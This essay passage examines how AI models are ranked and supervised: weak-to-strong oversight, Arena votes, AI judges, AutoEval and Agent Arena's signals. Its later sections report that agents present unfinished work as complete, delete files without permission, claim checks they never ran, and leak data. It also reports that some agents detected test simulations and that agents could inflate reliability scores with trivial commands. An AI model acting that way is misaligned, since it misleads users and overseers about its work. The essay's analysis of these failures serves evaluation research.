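Other researchers accept that the supervisor will make mistakes and study whether a strong model can learn the task correctly anyway. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the method as training a strong model on labels from a weaker one and testing whether the strong model becomes more accurate than the weaker one.

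A student can outperform its teacher because it doesn't have to copy every error. Suppose a teacher marks 80% of proofs correctly and gets the rest wrong at random. The student can't predict the random mistakes, so the best it can do is learn what makes a proof valid. But if the teacher always accepts a wrong proof when it is long and well laid out, the student can learn that habit too. More labels reduce the effect of random mistakes but make consistent ones easier to copy, much as more votes do on Arena.

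The teacher would also be a bad judge of whether the lesson had worked. A leaderboard based on the teacher's judgments would rank a student that had copied all the teacher's habits above one that marked every proof correctly, because the first would agree with the teacher 100% of the time and the second only 80%.

In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied how supervision changes as the gap in ability grows. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, they used four games, including debate and a contest over hidden flaws in code, and rated supervisors and supervised models on the Elo scale. At a given rating gap, the supervisor had the best chance of success in debate. In all four games, that chance fell as the supervised model grew stronger.

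One proposed solution is to work in steps, with people supervising a slightly stronger model, which then supervises a stronger one, and so on. The capability gap is smaller at each step, but the risk of failure accumulates. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of five steps succeeds only about 59% of the time.

Planning such a chain requires knowing how far apart the models are in capability. Carro and colleagues used benchmark leaderboards to show that their debater was stronger than their AI judges, and cited Arena's founding paper. The order of those models was probably clear enough, but the text ratings could show almost no gap between two current leaders even if one were far more capable. A company that relied on those ratings could then choose a supervisor that is unable to check the model it supervises. This is not yet a practical danger for these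 methods, because *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

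## Ranking signals that rest less on the voter's judgement

Planning a chain of supervisors requires a measure of capability that still works when ordinary users can't judge the answers. Some candidates change what voters judge, some replace the voters with experts or AI models, and some count events such as failed commands, so that nobody has to compare two answers. The case against votes is that most prompts no longer separate the models, voters miss many of the remaining differences, and style decides the rest. Each alternative addresses a different part of this problem but has errors of its own.

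### Votes after running the result

Arena's expert filter deals with saturation by selecting harder questions, while its web-development board asks models to build a website. A website has many parts that can go wrong, so two models are less likely to do equally well. Voters can also use the site and notice differences they would otherwise miss, such as a dead button, without reading any code.

In July 2026 Arena extended the idea to complete applications, with databases, user accounts and connections to outside services. Models can differ in more ways when building these, but users can't see many of the added parts, and they notice the colour scheme immediately. If both applications appear to work, users may well choose the better-looking one.

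Running the two models' programs doesn't always show which model is better, since 41% of the pairs that Lee examined on BigCodeArena were near-ties. Perhaps both programs usually worked, or perhaps voters tried only easy inputs, as students did in Wen and colleagues' pilot study. A platform could help by running the programs on a prepared set of difficult inputs and showing voters the results, so that voters don't have to think of inputs themselves.

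### Voters with a known background

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, which opened in September 2025, draws voters from the company's own network of contributors and can rank models separately by voters' country, education or profession.

Knowing a voter's profession helps only if the question falls within it. A pharmacist would catch the wrong dose of paracetamol syrup but might miss a mistake about inheritance law. Pharmacists also ask chatbots for recipes and travel plans, so the platform has to match prompts to voters' expertise to rank models on pharmaceutical knowledge. Even then, an expert may not have time to read two long proofs.

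Smaller groups also give less precise rankings. If nurses cast 2% of 500,000 votes on 50 models, each model would have about 400 votes from nurses and a margin of error of roughly 34 rating points. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text board.

A recruited pool may also have unusual tastes, because people who rate AI answers for a living have often worked under guidelines about what makes a good answer and may apply them when they vote. Scale also has a commercial interest. It sells training data to AI companies, and Meta, whose models compete in such rankings, bought 49% of it in 2025.

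### AI models as judges

An AI judge compares both answers and picks one. It can process two long proofs in about a minute, which removes the time constraint. Whether it detects more errors than a voter depends on its knowledge.

LMSYS (2024) built an automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, that cost $25 to run. On 20 leading models, it separated 87.4% of the pairs, meaning that their confidence intervals did not overlap. LMSYS also reported 89.1% agreement with Arena's ranking from English prompts, so the crowd was the standard for a good AI judge. Gao, Liu and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, likewise describe such systems as tools for ranking models by how well they match human preferences. By this standard, a judge is marked down for catching an error that most voters miss.

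AI judges also tend to favour their own writing. Arena reported in September 2026 that they choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose those same answers. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose them in 68%.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better in ways that voters miss, which could explain this difference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that earlier studies could not easily settle this because they relied mainly on subjective tasks. Questions with known answers allow a direct check, because a judge is plainly mistaken if it picks its own wrong answer over a rival's right one.

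Arena's fact-check gives AI judges a narrower task, but it applies only when at least one answer makes a claim that they can check on the web. Arena found such a claim in 76% of text comparisons, so the vote is the only evidence in the other 24%.

### AutoEval

Collecting votes on a new model takes time. In the meantime, AutoEval, which Arena launched on 30 July 2026, predicts them. Like RLHF, it uses a reward model, here trained on millions of past votes.

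AutoEval has the new model answer real prompts from the site that other models have already answered. The reward model scores the new model's answer and another model's answer to the same prompt, then converts the difference into a probability that the new model wins. A 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a win. Arena then fits a rating from these artificial votes and the human votes on other models, which takes less than an hour.

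AutoEval predicts live Arena scores well. Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate the models released afterwards. The ranking correlation with later live scores was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the higher-rated model over 90% of the time when the gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

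These figures measure agreement with voters, not accuracy about capability. If 52% of voters prefer model B because it writes longer answers, even though model A is right more often, a perfect version of AutoEval will predict that 52% prefer B. The system makes votes cheaper and faster to obtain but doesn't fix any of the problems that critics say votes have.

Arena also reports that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models. It attributes the gap to those models' difficulty with cases where neither answer is clearly better. The models may also disagree with voters because they sometimes notice errors that voters overlook. Because the comparison treats votes as correct, it can't distinguish a judge that is worse than the voters from one that is better.

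A high rank correlation can also hide mistakes at the top. Spearman's formula, the usual measure of rank correlation, is

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With 40 models, AutoEval could put the top eight in completely reversed order and still score 0.984 if it got the other 32 right. LMSYS warned in 2024 that this measure can be unreliable because it ignores how uncertain the rankings are.

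The results by size of gap are more informative, but few of the leading models are far enough apart for this to help. In the text ratings for 12–18 October, listed in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), only 11 of the 45 pairs in the top ten were more than 10 points apart.

A cheap automatic scorer that imitates the crowd's votes also makes it easier to tune models to please the crowd. A company that tests private versions of a model before release, as Meta did with Llama 4, could use such a scorer to compare thousands of them. Training on votes can also work well. In October 2026, Arena reported that an image model trained on 5 million of its votes, together with explicit quality criteria, had reached second place on the live text-to-image board. Pleasing the viewer may be the whole purpose of an image, but it is not the whole purpose of legal advice.

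### How many expert labels an AI judge can save

Someone still has to check some answers properly to learn whether an AI judge is right. If a laboratory wants to measure a new model's accuracy on legal questions, and a lawyer needs an hour to check each answer, the laboratory could have an AI judge mark thousands of answers and the lawyer mark a random sample of them. It can then use the sample to estimate the judge's average error and subtract that from the judge's average mark. Arena co-founder Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

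However, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that corrections of this kind can save at most half of the expert labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

The limit comes from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth, with each scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the laboratory needs 1 − ρ² times as many expert labels as it would without the judge. For example, take a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and three judges whose verdicts are also right 90% of the time:

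| Judge's behaviour | Wrong answers caught, out of 10 | Right answers rejected, out of 90 | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Catches half the errors | 5 | 5 | 802 |
| Catches all the errors | 10 | 10 | 556 |

All three judges are equally accurate, but the first is useless because it always gives the same verdict. The third is the best possible at this level of accuracy, and half of its alarms are false. As the evaluated model approaches perfection, the saving from such a judge rises towards one half but doesn't exceed it.

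A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more expert labels. Such a judge is easy to find for old models, because newer ones can grade them. A new model can also have one on tasks where answers are much easier to check than to find, such as factoring 30,031. The limit matters most for the newest model on work that is hard to check, since a laboratory may have no judge more accurate than the model. The limit is only on cost, because a laboratory that can afford all the expert labels doesn't need the judge.

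### Scoring what happens during the work

Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, does not ask users to compare two answers. Users give a task to an agent, an AI system that works in many steps, running commands and writing files. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 such tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, and the average session had about 16.5 tool calls, which are requests to run a command, search the web or use another tool.

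Arena chooses the agent's main model at random for each session. If users chose it themselves, they might give the hardest jobs to the strongest model, which would then fail more often than weaker ones. Random assignment prevents this bias, as it does in a drug trial.

At launch, the score combined five signals:

| Signal | What counted as a good result | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on the task was "approve" | User |
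| Praise vs complaint | The user praised the work more often than they complained | User |
| Steerability | The user accepted the fix after correcting the agent | User |
| Bash recovery | The agent needed few further commands to get past a failed one | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never called a tool that doesn't exist | Session log |

(Bash is a program that runs typed commands.) Arena's announcement also mentioned downloads and retries, but neither was one of the five signals. Downloads would be weak evidence of quality anyway, because the shop owner in the earlier example would download the database design that later changes the totals on old invoices.

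For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with a randomly drawn one. Suppose users approve 70% of tasks with model A and 60% with a randomly drawn model. A's effect on confirmed success is then +10 percentage points. If its effects on the other four signals are +6, +4, 0 and 0, its average effect, which Arena calls "net improvement", is +4.

On 13 August, Claude Opus 5 at its High setting had a net improvement of +12.19%, compared with +9.78% for Opus 4.8, according to Arena (2026). Opus 5 was not in the top fifteen on the November text board, so agent work seems to show strengths that text votes do not. But net improvement is relative to the average model on the board at the time, so an older model's score falls when stronger models join, even if it works as well as before. Scores from different months therefore aren't directly comparable.

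Long jobs are rarely saturated, and failed commands leave a record whether or not the user notices them. Agent Arena therefore partly addresses the critics' first two points, but three of its five signals still depend on the user. The shop owner who can't see the flaw in the database will click "approve" and may write "looks great", and a charming agent may earn more praise for the same work. The other two signals can't show whether the result is right, since an agent can run every command without an error and still calculate the wrong total.

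The choice of signals also affects the ranking. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, combines task completion, praise, steerability and reliability with commands. It puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and 158 ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. On task completion alone, Sonnet leads with 1,346 points, followed by Fable with 1,338 and Opus with 1,334. Fable's large overall lead must therefore come mainly from the other signals. On these figures, a user who cares only about task completion has little reason to pay Fable's median cost of $33.11 per task rather than Sonnet's $8.38, but a user who hates correcting an agent might choose Fable.

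### Two signals that Arena redefined

Arena changed two of the original signals within about four months of launch. One was steerability, which had measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out.

Suppose two agents each take 100 turns. Users correct agent A twice, and it fixes one of the two mistakes. They correct agent B 20 times, and it fixes 16. On the old measure, the share of corrected mistakes that the agent fixed, B wins by 80% to 50%, although A needed a tenth as many corrections and left one mistake unfixed instead of four. Arena noticed the problem because the newest models needed fewer corrections and got no credit for it. Since 30 September, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections weigh more heavily than a single one that the agent resolves at once.

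Random assignment makes users and jobs comparable across all sessions, but it did not make the old score a fair comparison, because that score covered only how well agents recovered from mistakes. A strong agent's few mistakes may come from the hardest jobs, while a weak agent's include many from easy jobs, so the strong agent may appear worse at recovering. Similarly, a hospital that prevents all but the worst complications may have a lower survival rate among patients who develop them.

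The new definition may also make steerability depend even more on the user's ability to notice errors. Previously, a mistake that the user overlooked did not affect steerability, because there was no correction to score. If a turn without a correction now counts as a success, the same mistake raises the score.

Bash recovery had a similar flaw. It measured how long an agent took to recover from a failed command, so an agent whose commands never failed got no credit. It also counted the next successful command as a recovery, even if that command was unrelated to the failure.

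Simple rules for recognising failures caused further errors. A search that finds nothing often returns a code that looks like a failure, and so does a test that correctly detects a bug. When an agent links several commands, the code may reflect only whether the last one worked, so the rules can miss an earlier error. On 12 October Arena replaced the rules with an AI judge that considers each command's purpose and result. Arena also renamed the signal "bash reliability" and began counting failures per command, and many models changed position in the ranking after these changes.

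The new signal is more sensible, but it relies on an AI judge again and creates a new way for agents to raise their scores without improving their work. An agent with 2 failures in 20 commands has a failure rate of 10%. If it also runs 20 trivial commands that succeed, such as listing the files in a folder, the rate falls to 5%. A company that trained its agents on this score might end up with ones that run more trivial commands.

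### The Alignment Index

A user may approve a job because the agent falsely says it has tested the result. In its launch post for Agent Arena, Arena described a version of this, which it called "bluffing", where an agent presents an unfinished job as complete.

On 8 October Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which ranks agents by how reliably they avoid unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. The first edition compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Arena found that newer generations generally did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

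Some of these failures are easier to establish than the quality of an answer. If an agent claims to have run the tests and its log contains no test, the claim is false, whatever the user thought of the result. This is an advantage over votes when voters can't see the errors. But the index measures good conduct, not capability, so a weak agent that honestly gives up on every difficult job could do well on it.

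The number of sessions also limits what the index can detect. With 90,000 sessions, each model has about 3,300 on average. A failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions would appear about three times per model, which is too few to compare models reliably. One that happens once in 10,000 would probably not appear at all for a given model.

Tests by Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart (Singapore AISI, 2026) show why conduct needs a separate score. The institutes gave three agents realistic jobs with simulated users, and none was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents often completed a task while looking at information they didn't need or passing it to someone who shouldn't have had it. A task-completion score would have counted those sessions as successes. The institutes also found gaps in how their AI judges interpreted what happened, and signs that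 some agents had detected the simulation. Detection should be less of a problem on Arena because its sessions come from real users.

### Tests with checkable answers

A test with an answer key doesn't need voters. Errors count against a model even if they look convincing, a friendly tone earns no points, and the test's designers can choose tasks that the leading models still fail. Such tests show large gaps between generations of models that score about the same on Arena's text leaderboard.

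These signals have their own weaknesses, including answers that leak into training data and scores that depend on the surrounding software. A single score can also hide how much a model's results vary between attempts. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* runs agents repeatedly on the same tasks and compares the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds with the chance that all k do. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99.97% of the time, but all five will succeed only 33% of the time. Princeton found a substantial gap between the two measures for every model.

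The first measure suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep the one that works. The second is closer to what a hospital needs when it summarises patient records every day. Arena's blind votes provide neither, because a voter normally sees only one answer from each model to a given prompt.

Princeton also tests whether agents can predict their own failures. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than earlier models' did, but they have not consistently improved at predicting which tasks they will solve. This matters to users who can't check the work. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its confidence is right on average but doesn't help the user tell which results are likely to be wrong.

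Answer keys work badly for requests that have many good answers. A program can check that a holiday plan stays within budget and that the museums are open on the right days, but it can't easily check whether a family with a toddler would enjoy the trip. Test designers can ask people or AI models to grade such plans against a list of criteria, but the result again depends on someone's judgement, and the list may leave out whatever makes one plan better than another.

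Taste and tone are even harder to check against an answer key. A condolence letter can get every name and date right and still be too cold to send. The person who asked for it knows the family and can tell after one reading, so a vote is better evidence than a test for this kind of request.
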